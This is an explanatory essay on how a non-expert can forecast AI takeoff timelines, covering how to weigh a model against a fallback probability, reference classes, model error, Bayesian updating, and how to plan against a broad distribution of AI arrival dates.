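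Two models can also share a premise, which comparing them won't reveal. Many forecasts come with no model. Forecasting tournaments often have 30 to 50 questions, so the best way to win is usually to get each one roughly right and move on. Readers then get a probability and some comments, without the sources or calculations behind them. One critic searched the 2023 study of AI risk for mentions of several well-known models and found only two references, both to a podcast appearance by Davidson.

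The critic thinks the two sides would have come closer together if they had worked from such models. That may be optimistic, since Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model and still got medians two years apart. But published reasoning would at least help readers combine forecasts, because they could see whether the forecasts rest on separate evidence. If three advisers each start from even odds and reach 70% on separate evidence, a reader who trusts them all should be at about 93%, but she should stay near 70% if all three relied on the same report.

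### Choosing a fallback

The fallback is the probability she would give if she learned that the model was no good. She can easily use a panel's median, but the forecasts can be out of date or the panelists can share a mistake. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. That was only five problems out of 15, so the size of the panel's error is uncertain, but earlier panels also expected too little progress on benchmarks.

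A panel's answer also isn't quite what she needs, because a superforecaster who said 8% had presumably given the fast view some weight already. If he gave 10% weight to a model that implied 30%, his probability without the model must have been about 5.6%, since 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5.6% is about 8%. She might still round up to 10%, given how panels have erred.

The other usual source is a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to provide a base rate. Suppose she divides the time since the start of 2011 into eight two-year periods and finds none in which AI progress tripled its pace. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 10 chance that it will triple in the next period. If she starts from 1957 instead and still finds none, there are 35 periods, and the chance falls to 1 in 37, or about 3%.

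People abuse reference classes by choosing one after seeing what number it gives. A sceptic can count from the 1950s, or count all the inventions that never accelerated their own development. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can choose Alexander's dozen or so replacements of one human species by another. Declaring AI too unusual for any reference class is also an abuse, because it leaves nothing to check the model's number against. A non-expert can protect herself a little by choosing the class before calculating anything, and by trying a second class to see how far the answer moves.

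People who expect a fast takeoff object that ordinary technologies are the wrong comparison, because AI may help design its successors, which steam engines never did. This is a good objection to basing the whole forecast on ordinary technologies, but a weaker one to using them for the fallback, which applies if the feedback argument fails. In that case, AI may well behave like other technologies.

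### Allowing for model error

She now has 30% from the model and 10% without it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the rule for combining them. If A means that the argument behind a forecast is sound, then

P(yes) = P(yes | A) × P(A) + P(yes | not A) × P(not A)

If she gives the model 60% trust, this comes to 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 22%.

Ord and colleagues developed the rule for tiny risks. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is one in a thousand, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) likewise separates the probability calculated within an argument from the lower confidence people should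 have once they allow for flaws in it.

The trust weight is the hardest input to estimate. Ord and colleagues suggest splitting it into the chances that the background theory is adequate, that the model applies it adequately, and that the calculations are correct. If she puts these at 80%, 80% and 95%, multiplying them gives a trust weight of about 61%. The numbers are guesses, but splitting the weight helps her remember to consider plain mistakes. Audits that Ord and colleagues cite found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real-world use, though many of those errors must have been harmless.

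| Trust in the model | Probability of "yes" | After an observation twice as likely if the answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 14% | 25% |
| 40% | 18% | 31% |
| 60% | 22% | 36% |
| 80% | 26% | 41% |
| 100% | 30% | 46% |

Changing her trust by ten points moves the probability in the middle column by only two points, because the model and the fallback are 20 points apart. So she has little reason to worry about whether her trust should be 50% or 70%. Her choice of trust would matter much more if the model gave 95%, since with the same fallback, 40% trust would give 44% and 60% trust would give 61%.

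Allowing for error moves her answer towards the fallback, which can mean raising it. If she had started with a model that gave 2%, the same weights would have raised her answer to about 5%. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere suggests that unknown factors should pull very high probabilities towards 50%. But he also thinks most surprises, such as a war or a pandemic that disrupts supply chains, would delay AGI. That is a reason to keep the fallback well below 50% when the question has a deadline.

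Sempere also worries that readers see a skewed selection of arguments. A small, clever group has spent years building the case that AI is dangerous, while people who find it absurd mostly work on other things. The case may therefore look stronger than it is, even to a fair-minded newcomer. One of his fellow forecasters pointed out that defenders of evolution, who were right, also had well-prepared answers to creationists. So being unable to answer an argument is weaker evidence for it than it feels, but the argument may still be right.

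### What the model leaves out

A model can also fail because nobody thought to include something important. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, Gloor describes several developments he missed and later felt he could have foreseen. During the Covid pandemic, he expected countries with and without lockdowns to differ more than they did, because he hadn't considered that people who read about crowded hospitals would stay home anyway. With AI, he didn't foresee that something like ChatGPT would suddenly make the public and politicians take the risks seriously. He also missed that companies would routinely connect early general AI to the internet, which made irrelevant much of the old debate about whether an AI could escape from a sealed computer.

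Gloor thinks the common mistake was to forecast one quantity well while ignoring how the world would react to it. This produced "incongruent" forecasts, which implied, for example, that people would keep visiting restaurants as normal while everyone knew somebody with the virus. He admits that this may be hindsight bias. The computer scientist Kaj Sotala replied that he had written years earlier about the financial pressure to release AI widely. Another reader had bought the book containing one of his discussions but never noticed the chapter. In that case, the problem was partly that people hadn't read the right forecast, which a newcomer can address by looking for critics before she settles on a model.

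The same test applies to METR's question. A forecast that AI progress will triple by 2028 is incongruent if it assumes that governments, investors and the public will carry on exactly as they do now. Alarm could lead to limits that slow progress, while rivalry between countries could bring in more money and speed it up. One reader of Gloor's post thinks speculation about disasters often underestimates how strongly people react to danger, which would make slower progress more likely here. Gloor suggests writing out detailed scenarios to catch such omissions. This is useful, though a vivid story can make one future seem likelier than it is.

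### What would change the answer

Before any new evidence arrives, she should write down what she will look for and how much it would change her forecast. Otherwise she can decide afterwards that she had expected whatever happened. One good candidate comes from the 2025 survey, in which METR asked participants how their answers would change if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. That closed most of the gap between the groups, but the medians are fragile because there were so few participants and their answers differed by orders of magnitude on several questions.

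The changes correspond to Bayes factors of about 2.5 for the superforecasters and 1.03 for the experts. Suppose the newcomer settles on 2, because she thinks there is a 60% chance of seeing such a result by the end of 2027 if the answer is "yes" and a 30% chance if it is "no". Her odds are 22 to 78. If she sees the result, they double to 44 to 78, a probability of about 36%. If she doesn't, her probability falls to about 14%. She has to write down both numbers, because not seeing the result is also evidence and should lower her forecast.

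AI performance on day-long research tasks would be poor evidence to base your confidence on. Both groups in the survey thought they would learn little from AI scoring above human level on RE-Bench, a benchmark of such tasks, because many of them already expected that by 2027.

She also has to be clear about what the observation is evidence for. In this example, it was twice as likely if the answer is "yes". If it were instead twice as likely when the model is sound, it would raise her trust in the model from 60% to 75%, but her probability of "yes" only from 22% to 25%. People often treat a model's successful prediction as if it confirmed everything else the model implies. She can't reuse evidence already in the model, either. She used the AI Futures team's view of 2027, which rests partly on METR's November estimate, so that estimate can't also be her new observation.

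### When to defer and when to say "I don't know"

A non-expert has the most reason to defer to forecasters when they have had feedback on similar questions and she has found nothing wrong with their reasoning. For next year's benchmark scores, she would do better to use the median forecast from a good group than to trust her own impression.

A newcomer can keep her own estimate if she has a reason others can check, such as knowing that a survey closed before an important result. *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends publishing the estimate made before deferring, but she has no such estimate if she built her 22% from other people's numbers. If she shares the 22%, she should list the 30%, 60% and 10% it came from.

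"I don't know" is the right answer when reasonable changes to her inputs would change her decision. Suppose she could defend a model probability from 15% to 45%, a fallback probability from 3% to 20%, and trust in the model from 40% to 80%. Her answer could then be anywhere from 8% to 40%. She can truthfully say she doesn't know and still take a cheap precaution, as the government can with its range of 5% to 40%.

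A newcomer should be more willing to say "I don't know" about what follows a takeoff. METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely four extreme events were, including world energy use halving or doubling in a year. The experts' median probabilities were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Supposing that AI progress had tripled, or even sped up tenfold, didn't close the gap, so any single probability a newcomer gave would mostly reflect which group she had decided to believe.

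### Acting on a broad distribution

People have to plan even when they are uncertain. In his post for Forethought, Toby Ord warns officials not to treat a broad distribution as permission to pick whichever date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider no eruption credible. Governments also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because by then they may have time only for hasty, blunt measures.

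Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for early arrival. But he thinks people who already work on the risks of AI may be neglecting projects that take five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have its full effect, and gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving sooner. That chance lowers the book's expected value by 20%, which often won't change the choice, since someone's best option is often several times better than the next best. Ord also grants that work done now is worth more because fewer people are doing it, which counts against slow projects.

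If AI arrives later, plans built around the people now in charge would also lose much of their value. By 2035 there will be a different US president, probably different leading AI companies, and perhaps a China that makes its own advanced chips. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord said it would be a mistake for everyone to make the same bet, and recommended that individuals specialise in early or late arrival so that the community covers both.

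One reader of Ord's post accepted the broad distribution but thought most people should still focus on early arrival, because each person's work would have more effect. If AI arrives early, the reader argued, fewer people will have worked on the problem, the danger will be greater, and plans will be easier to make because less will have changed. The reader also thought that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less likely to help if AI comes early. Another reader objected that AI companies also use the belief that AI is coming soon to justify pushing the technology forward.

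Part of this disagreement is about probabilities. Suppose one project helps only if AI arrives within five years and another helps only if it arrives later. At Ord's one in five chance of early arrival, the early project is the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good in its scenario as the late project would in its own. The reader who favoured early arrival put the chance that AI fully automates AI research within five years at 50%, and at those odds the early project only has to do more good than the late one. At Ord's odds, the threshold falls from four times to twice if the early project would also do half as much good as the late one when AI arrives late.

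Whether work on short timelines has more leverage is disputed. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares the leverage people would have if AI research were fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It measures leverage by multiplying how much people can reduce the risk of an AI takeover by how good the future would be without one. It estimates that a future without a takeover would be worth 30–50% more if automation came in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because very early automation makes extreme concentration of power more likely. Work aimed at 2027 would therefore have to reduce takeover risk by 30–50% more than work aimed at 2035 to do as much good.

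Forethought thinks researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may well meet that threshold. Donors probably can't, because organisations need years to hire and train enough people to spend large sums well. So a researcher and a donor could agree on every probability and still be right to plan for different dates.
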